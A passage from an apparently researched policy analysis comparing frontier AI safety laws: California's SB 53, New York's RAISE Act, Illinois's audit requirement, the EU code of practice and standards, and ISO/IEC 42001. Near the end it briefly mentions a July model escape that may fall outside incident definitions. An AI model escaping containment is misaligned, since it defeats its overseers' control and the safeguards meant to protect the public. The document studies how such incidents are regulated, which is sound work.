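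The older laws let Bonta challenge the unsafe testing itself, which SB 53 does not forbid unless a company's own framework does. More people can also use them. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states, led by the Iowa Attorney General's office, also cited consumer protection and privacy laws in demanding answers from OpenAI.

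### New York's deadline and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's law and ended up close to it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they also replaced much of the text with California's and dropped a requirement for outside audits. As in California, large developers must write and follow a safety plan.

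New York will require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. The wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) closely follows California's, so companies might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in New York either. Reports filed with New York are also exempt from public records law.

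New York has gone further in setting up a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office, help fund it and renew their disclosure statements every two years. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office made its first full-time hire only in September. Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would be a minimum standard of the kind SB 53 lacks. On 17 November the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

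AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's law with those of the other two states as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But Illinois also requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, an outside check that the other two states dropped. This is the first such requirement in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a promised test. Audits would help less if the framework itself promised too little, unless the auditors also judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

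### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published that July, explains how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and find its own way to show that it does.

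The safety chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Companies that sign the chapter must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and may proceed with a model only if its risks stay within those limits. They must also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

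The code therefore requires more substance than SB 53. To comply, Company B would need a stated limit and evidence that its model was within it, and just considering safeguards would not be enough. The company still proposes the limit itself. A signatory can also revise its framework if it explains why, though the AI Office receives the new version and can question it.

The Commission promised that, during the code's first year, it would work with signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice rather than treat them as having broken the code. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to enforce these duties and can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

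| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed |
| Minimum content | Ten subjects to describe | Largely modelled on California's | Four dangers to assess and limits on acceptable risk, which the company sets |
| Who can check | Attorney General, after the fact | State office and Attorney General | European Commission, which can test models |
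| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

### A fine or a six-week delay

A penalty changes what a company does only if breaking the rule costs more than following it. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which gives a rough measure of what following a safety rule might cost. The table compares the maximum fines with six weeks of revenue for two hypothetical companies, one at California's threshold for large developers and one much bigger.

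| | $500 million a year | $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in six weeks | $58 million | $2.3 billion |
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million, or 1.7% of that revenue | $1 million, or 0.04% |
| EU maximum | €15 million | $600 million, or 26% |

Customers keep paying for a company's older models during a delay, so the company does not lose all its revenue. But if the delay costs the larger company more than 0.04% of six weeks' revenue, paying California's fine for one violation is cheaper. Several violations would raise the total fine. A company might also expect to escape detection. If its chance of being caught is one in five, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $200,000.

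European fines are large enough to influence the decision if companies think the Commission will impose them. An order to withdraw a model could cost even more. In California, the remedies Bonta seeks under the older laws could cost OpenAI far more than a single SB 53 penalty.

### A legal duty waiting for its specification

HTTPS, DMARC and content credentials all had published specifications long before most companies had to use them. With part of the AI Act, the law came first. It sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but the technical standards that explain how to meet them are late.

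EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical details to a harmonised standard. The process has four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard.
2. Their committees, which include company experts, draft it and put it out for comment and a vote.
3. The Commission assesses the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows the listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

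The AI Act requires, for instance, that software for ranking job applicants have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard could specify how to measure accuracy and what to record, and the software's maker could then run the tests and keep the results. Without a standard, the maker has to devise its own method and persuade the authorities that the method is good enough. Following a standard is optional, but most companies prefer to do so because it is safer.

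| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for AI standards by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most high-risk duties due in August 2026 |
| October 2025 | With the standards late, CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed them up; a draft on quality management goes out for comment |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards |
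| May 2026 | EU legislators agree on fixed dates instead: December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

There was a good case for postponing the duties. Otherwise, companies would have had to spend money before knowing what would satisfy the authorities, and small firms would have found that hardest. The history of HTTPS also suggests that penalties work better once compliance is practical.

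But the Commission's first proposal would have given some companies an incentive to delay the standards they help to write, because a late standard could also have delayed their legal duties. The proposal's final deadlines limited this incentive, and fixed dates remove it entirely. With fixed dates, though, the duties could still begin before all the standards are ready.

Companies can meet the duties on frontier models through the code of practice until a harmonised standard for such models exists, so the delay does not directly affect those duties. The Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, although it does not give a presumption of conformity. The code took less than a year to draft, partly because independent experts wrote it with input from about a thousand participants and did not need agreement among national standards bodies.

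### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct failures. An outside certification body reviews the organisation's documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that staff follow the procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

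The certificate is evidence that a company has an organised process and that an outsider has examined it. This is more than SB 53 requires, and would help catch a company that wrote a policy and then ignored it. But the auditor certifies the management system, not the AI model. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, and a company can document a serious risk, decide to accept it and still keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products or offices.

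ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights from particular products. CEN and CENELEC are therefore writing a separate quality management standard. A customer could reasonably treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a sign of competent management, but it would be weak evidence that a frontier model was safe to release.

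### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, says that acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their methods, while the government collects information and checks their claims.

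Disclosure can also pressure companies through their reputations. The law firm Steptoe warns clients that if they break SB 53, they could lose the public's goodwill as well as face a fine. But customers mostly want capable models, and incidents reported only to the state cannot hurt a company's reputation.

Courts offer a stronger route. Bonta's case relies partly on comparing OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing with what happened. A company that had made no assurances would be harder to accuse of deception. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to ten subjects, which gives future prosecutors more statements to compare with a company's conduct. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations, so it is too early to say whether the comparison will succeed.

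Whistleblowers could reveal what companies' reports leave out. SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it.

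The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a hidden failure would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

Critics can also point out that a company may satisfy most of these laws with careful documents, without making its models safer. Company B could publish a vague framework, review it every year, file its summaries on time and never pay a fine. Staff who might have tested models would spend time on reports instead. Lawmakers did not expect disclosure to be enough to ensure safety. The RAISE Act's final text, published by the New York State Senate, repeats SB 53's statement that the aim is "to create more transparency",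 and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

Ziosi and colleagues agree that California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Getting that information is urgent if SB 53 is to produce the evidence its supporters want. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Under the present definitions, a low number could mean either that companies controlled their models or that escapes like the one in July did not count as incidents.
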